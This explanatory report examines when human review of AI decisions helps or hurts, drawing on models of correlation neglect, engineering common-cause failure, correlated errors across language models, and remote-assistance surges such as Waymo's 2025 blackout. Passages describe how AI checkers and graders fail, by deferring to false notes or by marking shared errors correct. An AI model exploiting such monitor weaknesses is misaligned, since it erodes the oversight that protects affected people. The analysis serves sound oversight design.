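In November, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, applied the idea to yes-or-no decisions in which both answers are equally likely beforehand. In their model, the person and the AI each see some of the available clues and add them up into a score. A positive score favours yes and a negative one favours no. Three quantities describe the situation:

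- *H*, the person's capability, which is greater the more informative her clues are.
- *A*, the AI's capability, defined in the same way.
- λ, the overlap, which is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has.

When the right answer is yes, the person's score has an average of *H* and a variance of 2*H*. Her accuracy depends on the average divided by the standard deviation, which comes to √(*H*/2). The function Φ, the area under a standard bell curve to the left of a given value, converts this ratio into a probability of being right:

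accuracy alone = Φ(√(H / 2))

The same formula with *A* in place of *H* gives the AI's accuracy. Now consider a person who fully trusts the AI but ignores the overlap. She simply adds the two scores. The total has an average of *H* + *A*, but the shared clues count twice and make it more variable, so

accuracy together = Φ((H + A) / √(2 × (H + A + 2λA)))

Seeing the AI's answer lowers her accuracy when the ratio inside this formula is smaller than √(*H*/2). Squaring both sides and multiplying out gives

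H² + 2HA + A² < H² + HA + 2λHA

Subtracting H² + HA from both sides and dividing by HA leaves 1 + A/H < 2λ, or

A / H < 2λ − 1

Assistance therefore makes this person worse when the AI's capability, relative to hers, is below (2 × overlap) − 1. If the overlap is 0.5 or less, that threshold is zero or negative, so assistance can't hurt her.

Suppose a person is right 80 per cent of the time and consults an AI that is right 70 per cent of the time, with an overlap of 0.8. These accuracies correspond to *H* = 1.42 and *A* = 0.55, so *A*/*H* is 0.39, which is below the threshold of 0.6. The total score has an average of 1.97 and a standard deviation of 2.39. The ratio of the two is 0.824, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 79.5 per cent. She therefore makes about five more mistakes in every 1,000 cases than she would alone. If she had allowed for the overlap correctly, she would have reached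 80.2 per cent, only slightly better than deciding alone.

The formulas also show when the AI should decide alone. For the same person and overlap, an AI that is less than about 74 per cent accurate lowers her accuracy. Between 74 and 82 per cent, she and the AI are more accurate together than either is alone. Above 82 per cent, the AI is most accurate without her. In this model, if a person keeps ignoring the overlap, any AI that improves enough will eventually be more accurate without her.

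The harm from consulting a weak AI is small, though. Even if the AI had no clues of its own, a fully trusting person who is right 80 per cent of the time would lose at most about 1.4 percentage points of accuracy. She could lose more by trusting it too much, which is a separate case in the model.

### Under-reliance in ChatBench

Kong and colleagues also estimated how people behave, using data from ChatBench, an experiment with online workers. The workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with help from GPT-4o or a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8b. The analysis covers 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers.

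Workers' accuracy rose from 61 per cent without AI to 82 per cent with it. Workers who used GPT-4o got 85.1 per cent right, compared with 88.4 per cent for GPT-4o alone. Those who used Llama got 79.5 per cent right, compared with 78.7 per cent for Llama alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The workers gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.285, a little over a quarter of the weight it should have had. The overlap was low, at 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. In the model, people who ignore the overlap and give the AI this little weight become less accurate only if the overlap exceeds about 0.86, so double-counting can't explain why the workers were less accurate than GPT-4o. They were less accurate because they relied on it too little. When they disagreed with GPT-4o, they followed it 70 per cent of the time. A simulated rule that followed it about 92 per cent of the time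 would have raised their accuracy to 87.7 per cent.

This under-reliance is easier to excuse than the figure of a quarter suggests. The researchers calculated the proper weight from each model's success rate on each question over up to 50 attempts, a rate that a worker who saw the model answer once could not have known. With Llama, the simulated rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers, apparently because the workers could read the model's reasoning and spot some of its mistakes.

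The result matches the weights in the radiology experiment, and *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also finds that people underweight AI advice. But telling people to trust AI more would not always help. According to the model, a person who ignores a high overlap is better off giving a weak AI less than its full weight, because that reduces the damage from double-counting.

### When the person never sees the AI's answer

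A person can count shared evidence twice only if she sees the AI's answer. She doesn't see it on a separate route, so the argument from the model against assisted review does not apply, and she will be just as accurate as she was before the organisation bought the AI. Full automation may still be cheaper, and a separate route can still lead to worse decisions if someone settles disagreements between the person and the AI badly. But the findings from ChatBench and the radiology experiment support keeping the person and the AI separate as much as they support removing the person.

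*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 50 unpublished research problems from experts in theoretical physics, who also supplied the answers. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, working separately from the experts and without human hints, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3 per problem. After the final runs, an automated analysis of the answers found that the wording of two problems left a convention open, so the grading key accepts each convention the AI systems had chosen.

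Supporters of automation see a score like this as a reason to be cautious about human checkers. They argue that an expert would need a very good reason to overrule such an AI, and that working out her own answer could take a day. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* that expert re-grading revealed broken evaluations, so some of an AI's apparent errors may be errors in the test.

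But the test itself relied on a second route, because the researchers could measure the AI's accuracy only by comparing its answers with ones that experts had supplied. This route was not fully separate from AI, since some experts had used AI tools to solve their problems. Chandra and colleagues also say that research still needs human experts, because physicists have to choose good questions and build theories before there is anything to calculate.

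### Rare failures, changing conditions and accountability

An AI with the best average accuracy can still fail badly on a particular group. If it makes ten errors in 1,000 cases, all ten might involve patients with the same rare disease, so that almost every patient with that disease is wrongly refused. A hundred errors by many clinicians would probably be more scattered, and a patient could ask another clinician to look again. If every company uses the same AI, the next company will refuse the patient too. The average also treats all errors as equally serious. An AI that makes a tenth as many errors as people does more harm than they do if each of its errors is more than ten times as damaging.

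These failures justify adding a person only if she would do better on the same cases. Santoro doubts that she would, because a tired operator with seconds to act may also mishandle a situation too unusual for a model trained on extensive data. *Confirmation bias* cites some evidence for his view, a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues in which people working with an AI did no better than the AI alone, even on examples unlike its training data. The radiologists did do better than the AI when it was uncertain, but an organisation that sends people only the uncertain cases will miss the AI's confident mistakes.

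An AI's accuracy can also change after the test that justified automation. Suppose an AI is wrong in 1 per cent of familiar cases but in 30 per cent of cases involving a new treatment, while people are wrong in 5 per cent of both. The AI becomes less accurate than people overall once the new treatment accounts for about 14 per cent of cases. If the AI decides everything, the organisation may not notice, because nobody finds out whether a patient would have benefited from a treatment she never had, and its staff may have lost the skill to take over by the time it does.

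Old measurements can also mislead organisations into keeping people involved. An organisation that kept people on its fact-checking after testing GPT-4o in 2024 would have had much less reason to do so by mid-2026. The decision to automate fully or keep people involved should therefore not rest on a single test.

Some decisions also need a person who can explain them, listen to objections and answer for the result. Santoro argues that responsibility can extend to the engineers, buyers and commanders behind a system. He would judge these people using the distinctions military law already makes between honest mistakes, negligence and deliberate wrongdoing. That might deter careless design, but a patient who is wrongly refused needs someone with the authority to reverse the decision. That person could hear appeals without reading every file.

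Someone also has to decide which errors matter most, however accurate the AI is. The typical radiologist in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues treated a false alarm as half as bad as a missed diagnosis. An AI that decides alone also needs such a ratio, and a hospital that changed it would cause either more unnecessary tests or more undetected disease.

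## Do the two routes fail on the same cases?

A separate route protects against an AI's errors only if the person following it is usually right when the AI is wrong. In the earlier example of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, the AI made 40 errors, and a person who made 100 independent errors repeated 4 of them. If she is instead wrong in 30 per cent of the cases the AI gets wrong, she repeats 12, and nobody notices because the two answers match.

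The disputes also become harder to settle. Suppose that she still makes 100 errors in total, but the second person, who settles the disputes, finds the same cases hard. The second person then gets about 16 of the 116 disputes wrong, and the organisation ends up with about 28 wrong decisions instead of 17. In the same example, a reviewer who accepted 70 per cent of the AI's errors and changed none of its right answers also left 28 wrong decisions. So a separate route can lose all of its advantage over review without anyone on it becoming less accurate overall.

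### How engineers estimate common-cause failure

*An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) traces each common-cause failure to a shared cause and a coupling mechanism, which exposes all the components to that cause. If damp disables two pumps in the same room, for example, the damp is the shared cause and the pumps' location is the coupling mechanism.

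Nuclear engineers estimate the risk from experience. Idaho National Laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates* draws on failures that US plants have reported. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, explain the usual calculation, which gives an "alpha factor" for each number of components *k*:

αₖ = failure events in which exactly k components fail / all failure events

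For a pair of motor-driven pumps that should start on demand, they give α₂ as about 1.07 per cent. Suppose each pump fails to start once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures were independent, both pumps would fail together once in a million attempts. With this alpha factor, both fail together about 21 times in a million. That is far more often than if the failures were independent, but a plant with only one pump would have 1,000 failures in a million.

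The figure also varies with the cause. It is about 3.5 per cent for failures caused by the pumps' surroundings, 1.9 per cent for human error and 1.5 per cent for faulty design. Estimating it is getting harder because common-cause failures have become rare. The database contains 164 for the five years to 2001 but only 13 for the four years to 2020.

An office could calculate a similar ratio by dividing the number of cases that both routes get wrong by the number that at least one gets wrong. In the 1,000-case example, the ratio is 3 per cent if errors are independent (4 of 136) and 9 per cent if the person repeats 12 of the AI's errors (12 of 128).

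### Hard cases are hard for everyone

Two decision-makers who never communicate can still make the same mistake because the case is difficult. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested this with computer programs. In multi-version, or N-version, programming, several people separately write the same program, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The method was expensive, but people have started experimenting with it again because language models write extra versions cheaply, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

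Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and ran every program on a million random tests. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests, a figure derived from the paper's test statistic. This actually happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of them eight programs failed.

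The students were not supposed to discuss the project, and the common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all appeared in programs from both universities. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds numbers. About half of all the faults affected two or more programs.

Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and that testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. The second explanation could also apply to AI. If developers correct the errors that human testers notice, the remaining errors will tend to be ones that people overlook.

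The experiment involved one small program, and Knight and Leveson warn that the result may not extend to other programs. Supporters of multi-version programming criticised the work. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of misdescribing it.

Cancer screening offers a rough comparison. In the German study by Lehnen and colleagues, two radiologists missed 10 of the 115 cancers that either route found, and the AI missed 13. If those misses were independent, only one or two more cancers would have escaped both routes. But after standard double reading in the Swedish MASAI trial, doctors later diagnosed 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, which would be about 27 in a group the size of the German one. The two programmes differ, and some of these cancers grew after the screening, but others were probably too faint on the image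 for either a radiologist or software to find.

### Shared files and shared staff

When both routes rely on the same information, they can make more joint errors than expected by chance. If the clinician in the Medicare pilot works from a summary written by the software, and the summary leaves out a decisive record in 1 per cent of files, both routes will get about 10 cases in 1,000 wrong for that reason alone, compared with the 4 that chance would produce. The clinician could not prevent these errors by reading the summary more carefully.

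*When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes how a shared input that nobody had considered, volcanic ash, stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 over the Indian Ocean in 1982. The crew restarted them after the aircraft had glided down out of the ash cloud. The industry had thought the failure of all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault.

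Engineers reduce the risk of both routes failing on the same cases by giving each route a different source of information. For example, some aircraft measure altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite. The clinician could read the original notes instead of the summary, although a mistake in the notes could still cause errors in both routes.

Two otherwise separate routes can fail together if the same people work on both. Downer reports that three engines failed on a Lockheed L-1011 because the same staff had serviced all of them and left out the seals on every oil line. Airlines that fly twin-engined aircraft across wide oceans must now have different people do the same job on each engine. For the same reason, an organisation might have different teams write the AI's instructions and the clinicians' manual.

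### Different AI models, same wrong answers

The European rocket Ariane 5 had a backup guidance computer identical to the main one. On its first flight in 1996, a number too large for the software shut down both within milliseconds of each other. An organisation that runs two copies of one AI model takes a similar risk. Researchers have measured how often different models, including models from different companies, make the same mistakes.

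Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, against 33 per cent if they had picked at random. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes but be less useful as checks on each other.

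Picking at random is a lenient comparison, because models are more likely to choose some wrong answers than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, correct for this by estimating how strongly each question leads other models to the same wrong answer. They tested 38 models on ten sets of questions. They also measured how alike each pair of models was by compressing their answers to unrelated, open-ended prompts, since two texts that share patterns take up less space when compressed together.

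Pairs of models with the most similar writing averaged 0.167, and those with the least similar averaged 0.086, on a scale where 0 means no more shared failure than expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. Choosing models that write differently might roughly halve the shared failure beyond chance, though the study shows only a correlation.

Shared errors undermined voting in a test on Colombian law. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, so in about nine in ten of the majority's errors, some model had the right answer. A lawyer could have used the disagreement to find questions to check, but not to work out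 which model was right.

These studies compare AI models with each other, so they provide little evidence on whether people share a model's errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues cite research on creative tasks in which models' answers resembled each other much more than people's answers did. Kong and colleagues estimated that online workers and GPT-4o relied on largely different evidence. A person may therefore be a better second route than another model, though this will depend on the task.

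### People who lean on each other

People may do less when they know someone else is doing the same job, an effect psychologists call social loafing. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey tested this with 36 people in a simulated chemical plant (*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, 2016). They had to order supplies, change coolant and monitor an automated system by opening the raw data behind its reports. Some participants believed they were monitoring alone, while others believed a partner was checking the same reports.

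People working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 reports, compared with 85 for those who thought they had a partner. Together, two partners covered 125 reports, which was not significantly more than one person alone. Two people working independently, each as hard as the solo participants, would have covered about 137.

Cymek's later paper, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), reports two experiments aimed at finding a remedy. People who worked in pairs and expected the researchers to judge only the team each found 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone, and together they did no better than one person. When pair members expected feedback on their individual performance, each monitored about as well as someone working alone, and the pair did better than one person.

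If two people miss failures independently, a 25 per cent drop from loafing cancels the benefit of a partner only when one person working alone would find at least 89 per cent of the failures. If one person alone would find half of them, two people who each find 37.5 per cent would together find about 61 per cent.

Skitka's NASA study of two-person crews also found no benefit from a partner. She compared 48 students flying the simulated aircraft alone with 48 pairs. On average, students missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce and followed 3.25 of its six wrong directives. Neither figure depended on whether they had a partner. Students whose training explained both kinds of error followed 2.59 wrong directives, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they did not miss fewer events.

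Those crews had little chance to act as separate routes, because both members saw the aid's messages, only the pilot pressed the buttons, and the co-pilot had 75 multiplication problems to solve. The study is therefore better evidence against adding a second reviewer than against having a second person decide without the AI.

### Can redundancy reduce safety?

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts called for more guards at American nuclear plants. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that extra guards could make the plants less safe. He gave three reasons: an added component can introduce a failure that disables the whole system, people may shirk when others share their task, and those in charge may take more risks because they feel protected.

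Downer illustrates the first reason with an imaginary aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one in ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of disaster is about 2.8 per cent. With four, the chance that all of them fail almost disappears, but an explosion becomes more likely, so the chance of disaster rises to about 3.9 per cent. Among guards, a recruit who helps the attackers is the equivalent of an explosion.

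To model shirking, Sagan assumed that one guard is 75 per cent effective and that each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the conclusion depends heavily on that assumption. He thought it more plausible that each extra guard would reduce the others' effectiveness by a fixed proportion. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds, calculated from these assumptions.

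| Number of guards | Sagan: each loses 15 points per extra guard | Bunn: each loses 15% per extra guard | Bunn: each loses 5% per extra guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

In the table, a second guard helps under every assumption, and most separate routes would add only one person. But the table also treats guards as independent apart from shirking, so it leaves out Sagan's first problem, common-cause failure. Ghaffarzadegan simulated all three of Sagan's problems in *How a System Backfires*. Common-cause failures made extra guards backfire, and shirking made this worse, but greater risk-taking did not make them backfire by itself. The simulation tests whether Sagan's reasoning is consistent, not how real guards behave.

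Backups have led to riskier operation in at least one serious case. NASA knew that the O-rings, which sealed joints in the Space Shuttle's boosters, were unreliable. Downer, citing the sociologist Diane Vaughan, says that managers stayed confident because each ring had a backup, until the loss of *Challenger* in 1986. A hospital could make the same mistake if it tested its AI less thoroughly because a clinician also reads the files, while the clinician read them faster because the AI does too. Donald Norman, a design researcher, writes in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) that dedicated workers often defeat safeguards that get in the way of their work.

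Downer mainly objects to how engineers prove that a system is safe. Aviation regulators want critical systems to fail no more than once in a billion hours, which nobody can confirm in a laboratory. Engineers therefore multiply the failure rates of redundant components. The accuracy of the result depends on the components failing independently, and designers can separate them only in the respects they have thought of. A clinic that hides the AI's answer from its clinician has removed one link between the two routes, but both may still rely on the same records and guidelines and have the same blind spots.

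### What partial independence is worth

Downer accepts that diversity makes systems safer, though less so than full independence would. Knight and Leveson's results show that the remaining benefit can be large. From their tables, an average program failed on about 702 of the million tests, and an average pair failed together on about 13, some 36 times as many as independence would predict. Yet a second program would still have given a different answer in about 98 per cent of the first one's failures, and so exposed them. One program accounts for half of all the failures, but the share exposed stays above 96 per cent without it.

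People deciding difficult cases will probably share far more errors than these programs did. But a person who repeats 12 of the AI's 40 errors gives a different answer on the other 28, so the organisation has a chance to correct those errors.

Bunn argues that organisations can measure shirking and similar effects. He proposes using the mock attacks that nuclear plants already stage to compare guard forces of different sizes. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot establish independence for software that must almost never fail. But an organisation whose AI is wrong in 4 per cent of cases will soon have errors to study.

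### A second AI as the separate route

A second AI costs much less than a second person and can check every case, but it may defer to the first AI, much as people do. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had language models look for security flaws in computer code, using notes from a conventional analysis program. Some notes wrongly listed a missing safety check as present, and others wrongly listed an existing check as missing. The study covered 16,572 audits and 11 model set-ups from four vendors.

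False assurances reduced the share of real flaws that models found by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to look for the supposedly missing check and find it. If the same happens with patient files, an AI checker would be better at catching a refusal that wrongly calls a record missing than an approval that wrongly calls it present.

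Telling models to treat assurances as claims to verify worked well at first, but the result did not replicate. Liu and Gao had more success with a separate step, in which they had the model check each note against the code and then showed it which notes had failed. This raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. Another model's gain was about half as large and not statistically significant.

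A second AI that sees the first one's answer is therefore only another reviewer. Hiding the answer stops the second AI from deferring to it, but doesn't remove the errors that both models make independently. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that when one model graded others, it overrated those less accurate than itself because it marked the errors it shared with them as correct. The effect was especially strong for models from the same company as the grader.

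Still, a second AI used as a filter can remove some errors with few human judgments. Suppose that in the 1,000-case example, a second model also makes 40 errors, 20 of them the same as the first model's. The two disagree on 40 cases, which go to a person. If she gets 30 per cent of these wrong, 32 errors remain, 8 fewer than with the first AI alone. A separate human route with the shared errors described earlier removes about 12, but requires 1,116 judgments rather than 40. The second AI can't replace that route in every role, because it offers no protection during an outage that affects both models and doesn't give a patient a human to appeal to.

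### Measuring shared errors at work

An organisation can find out how separate its routes are by recording both answers before either decider sees the other's. Someone who knows neither answer then has to establish the right one, for as many cases as the organisation can afford. The useful figure is

shared-error ratio = share of the AI's errors that the person repeats / person's overall error rate

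The ratio is 1 if the person's errors are independent of the AI's. It is 3 in the example where the person repeats 30 per cent of the AI's errors but is wrong in 10 per cent of all cases.

The sample must include cases on which the routes agree, because checking only the disputes would miss every shared error. Shared errors are rare among agreed cases. A sample of 100 would contain one or two on average if the person repeats 12 of the AI's 40 errors, and usually none if she repeats 4. Even with all 1,000 cases checked, 12 repeats in 40 AI errors would be compatible with a true rate of anywhere from 17 to 47 per cent. That range is narrow enough to reject independence, but too wide to predict the number of shared errors closely. An organisation with fewer cases could plant some with known answers, or use cases where the truth emerges later, as it does with interval cancers.

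It also helps to record the cause of each shared error, as nuclear engineers do for pump failures. If most come from missing pages, the clinician can phone the doctor's office before refusing a request. If most involve one rare disease, those files should go to a specialist.

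## Can people take over when the AI fails?

Even a person who makes quite different mistakes from the AI is no use as a fallback if she answers too late. When an AI fails or its confidence drops, the work sent to people can multiply within minutes, while the number of people available to do it stays the same. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had this problem in San Francisco on December 20, 2025.

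### The San Francisco blackout

A fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sends a request to a remote employee to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company's first account of the event, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

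In January, Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities regulator a fuller account. The timeline below combines that account with the power company's times, from Smart Cities Dive (2025), and the mayor's text messages to Waymo's chief executive, from Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic lights go dark |
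| 1:09 p.m. | The power company records the start of a major outage |
| About 3 p.m. | The outage peaks at about 130,000 customers. Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal |
| 5:46 p.m. | The mayor texts that a Waymo car is blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |

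Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the state's definition of needing outside help. In more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) referred to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure seems to count stops rather than cars.

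According to SFCTA's account of a city hearing on March 2, 2026, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. Waymo's phone line for emergency services was also overloaded. The Voice of San Francisco reports that city staff called it 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. Since July 2026, a state law has required companies to connect emergency crews with a human operator within 30 seconds, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

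The cars could mostly handle the dark intersections, so the failure was in the human check, which Waymo had introduced as a precaution when it had far fewer cars. Its main remedy has been to reduce how often cars request these checks. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there more context. An internal alert also warns staff of a sudden rise in requests about dark signals. Waymo told the hearing that it had also improved staffing for major incidents, but would not give numbers.

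Supporters of full automation can fairly cite this case, though Waymo's accounts omit how many of the 7,000 crossings needed a confirmation and how often the remote employee told the car to wait. Without those figures, it is hard to judge how much safety the check added. The two technical fixes also apply only to blackouts. On July 4, 2026, Waymo cars caused another traffic jam when their batteries ran out in heavy holiday traffic, according to KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026).

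### How a surge overwhelms the people on call

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The assistants answer requests and don't watch the cars continuously. One person can support that many cars only if few of them need help at the same time. Outsiders can't calculate the safety margin because, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), none of the seven companies that answered a US senator's inquiry disclosed how often remote staff intervene.

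An invented example shows how thin the margin can be. An AI handles 1,000 cases an hour and refers 2 per cent of them to people, who need ten minutes for each. Twenty cases arrive every hour, and four people can decide 24, so four are enough. In general, if *n* cases arrive per hour, the AI refers a share *r* of them, and *s* people each need *m* minutes per case,

growth of the backlog per hour = n × r − 60 × s / m

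When the result is negative, the backlog shrinks or stays at zero.

| Share of cases referred | Cases for people per hour | Growth of the backlog with four people | People needed to keep up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | none | 4 |
| 3% | 30 | 6 an hour | 5 |
| 20% | 200 | 176 an hour | 34 |
| 100% (AI unavailable) | 1,000 | 976 an hour | 167 |

The four people fall behind when the AI refers more than 2.4 per cent of cases. If an unusual event raises the share to 20 per cent for two hours, a backlog of 352 cases builds up. Once referrals return to normal, the team can clear only four more cases an hour than it receives, so it needs another 88 hours to catch up. If the team took cases in order, someone whose case arrived at the end of the event would wait almost 15 hours for a decision.

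To keep up with 200 cases an hour, the team could spend only 72 seconds on each. That is too little time to read a file, so people would be tempted to accept whatever the AI suggested, and the human route would no longer work as a separate safeguard.

On a road, waiting also creates more work, because a stopped car holds up the traffic behind it. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. Staff should then first help the car whose removal frees the most others, even if its request came last. Smith suspects that many companies in the industry have poor systems for sorting and assigning requests, which can make delays worse than a staff shortage alone would. Waymo told the hearing that it had since introduced a form of triage.

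A company can borrow staff from elsewhere when a surge affects only one city. At the hearing, a Waymo manager said the company can add remote assistants as demand rises. Borrowing staff works less well if a faulty software update causes the surge, because cars in every city could send help requests at once. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

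### Rebuilding a picture of the situation

Even someone who is free immediately needs time to understand what is going on. San Francisco's supervisors worried that some of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines. But Waymo puts the typical delay in its connection at about 0.15 seconds for assistants in the United States and 0.25 seconds for those abroad, so distance explains almost none of the waiting. A takeover is in time only if

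time to notice + time in the queue + time to understand + time to act < time until harm

Experiments with automated cars have measured the last two human steps. In 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control when nothing urgent was happening. Half of them did so within about 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 seconds if they had been busy with another task, but the slowest took almost 26 seconds. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers' steering took 35 to 40 seconds to become stable after a takeover.

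In 2009, the crew of Air France Flight 447 failed to recover the aircraft after its autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic. Ice had blocked the speed sensors. A pilot took the controls within seconds, but the crew apparently never recognised that the aircraft had stalled. It hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

Office staff usually have more time, but they may also have more information to piece together. If the software in the Medicare pilot stopped working at midday, a clinician would need to know which requests were waiting, which were urgent and which records the software had already requested. If only the software held that information, she would not know which file to open first. She would also work more slowly if she was out of practice.

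Hospitals have long had to cope with computer outages. In 2018, Ethan Larsen and colleagues analysed 76 reports of safety problems that occurred while electronic patient records were unavailable. Nearly half involved laboratory orders or results. In 35 of the reports, the hospital had no procedure for the outage or staff didn't follow it. Staff carried out the procedure successfully in only 21. The reports show that a written procedure is not enough, and that patients can come to harm even when staff follow it. Staff wrote them because something had gone wrong, so they don't measure how often hospitals cope well.

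### AI outages in 2026

On the morning of September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages. Outages are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, calls it unusual for all three services to go down together. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI blamed a routing error, which it fixed in about half an hour, though more errors followed. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, reported an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, and some of its services were down for about three and a half hours. Xinhua adds that SpaceXAI's outage affected other companies that use its computers, but that no public information confirms a common cause.

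The coding tool Cursor uses models from several companies, which should make it less vulnerable when one of them fails. It still had problems, which it attributed to simultaneous trouble with Grok and Claude, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. A second AI supplier is therefore a useful fallback for most outages, but not all.

People can also lose access to a model that is still running. During an outage on April 15, people already logged in to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could keep using it, but others could not log in, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude.ai, API, Claude Code* (2026). International Business Times' *Is Claude Down Now?* (2026) reports that many users checked outage trackers and social media or looked for another service.

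When AI agents work unattended, nobody may be present to take over if they fail. In Outlook Business' *Claude users reported problems across Chat, Code, the app and API*, one user predicted that people who had left agents running overnight would find the work undone in the morning. Reports like these give little information about how organisations coped. A hospital that used Claude to sort urgent cases could not wait a few hours for it to return, as a programmer usually can.

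### What a working fallback contains

Many organisations have a plan for working without AI but have never tested it under realistic conditions. In *What happens to your bank when AI systems go offline unexpectedly?*, Galletti and Goldman question whether banks' manual procedures would work at scale with today's staff and skills. AI often filters or ranks large volumes of transactions before employees see them, and some banks have cut back the older procedures that did this work. A bank may also have to suspend an AI that is running normally if its risk managers no longer trust the output.

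One proposal for high-hazard sites such as chemical plants would require managers to show in a test that the site could run for 72 hours without AI and stay within agreed limits. They would measure how long staff took to gain safe manual control, how many errors they made and how many of them had taken part in drills.

Taking over from the AI starts with triggers that leave little room for argument. A plant might switch the AI off when its sensor data are corrupted, when its adjustments make the process oscillate, or when its advice conflicts with what an operator can see. Waymo's new alert for a surge in requests is one such trigger. In December, Waymo suspended service about 55 minutes after requests surged. Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have trouble.

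Someone on duty must also have the authority to act on the trigger. Under the proposal, the operator at the controls could switch the AI off without asking the team that runs it. A shift supervisor would decide how long it stayed off, and security staff would investigate the cause but could not veto an urgent decision. In San Francisco, by contrast, the mayor was texting Waymo's chief executive about individual blocked streets. She told him later that evening that the company had failed to inform him when it cleared the streets.

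The site then needs a time target, such as stabilizing the process within 30 minutes, and tools that work without the AI. In a chemical plant, these tools include the ordinary control screens, alarms, drawings and written procedures. In the Medicare pilot, they might be a regularly saved list of open requests, the patients' original notes and the coverage rules. Government guidance on AI in industrial systems advises operators to plan how to return to conventional control.

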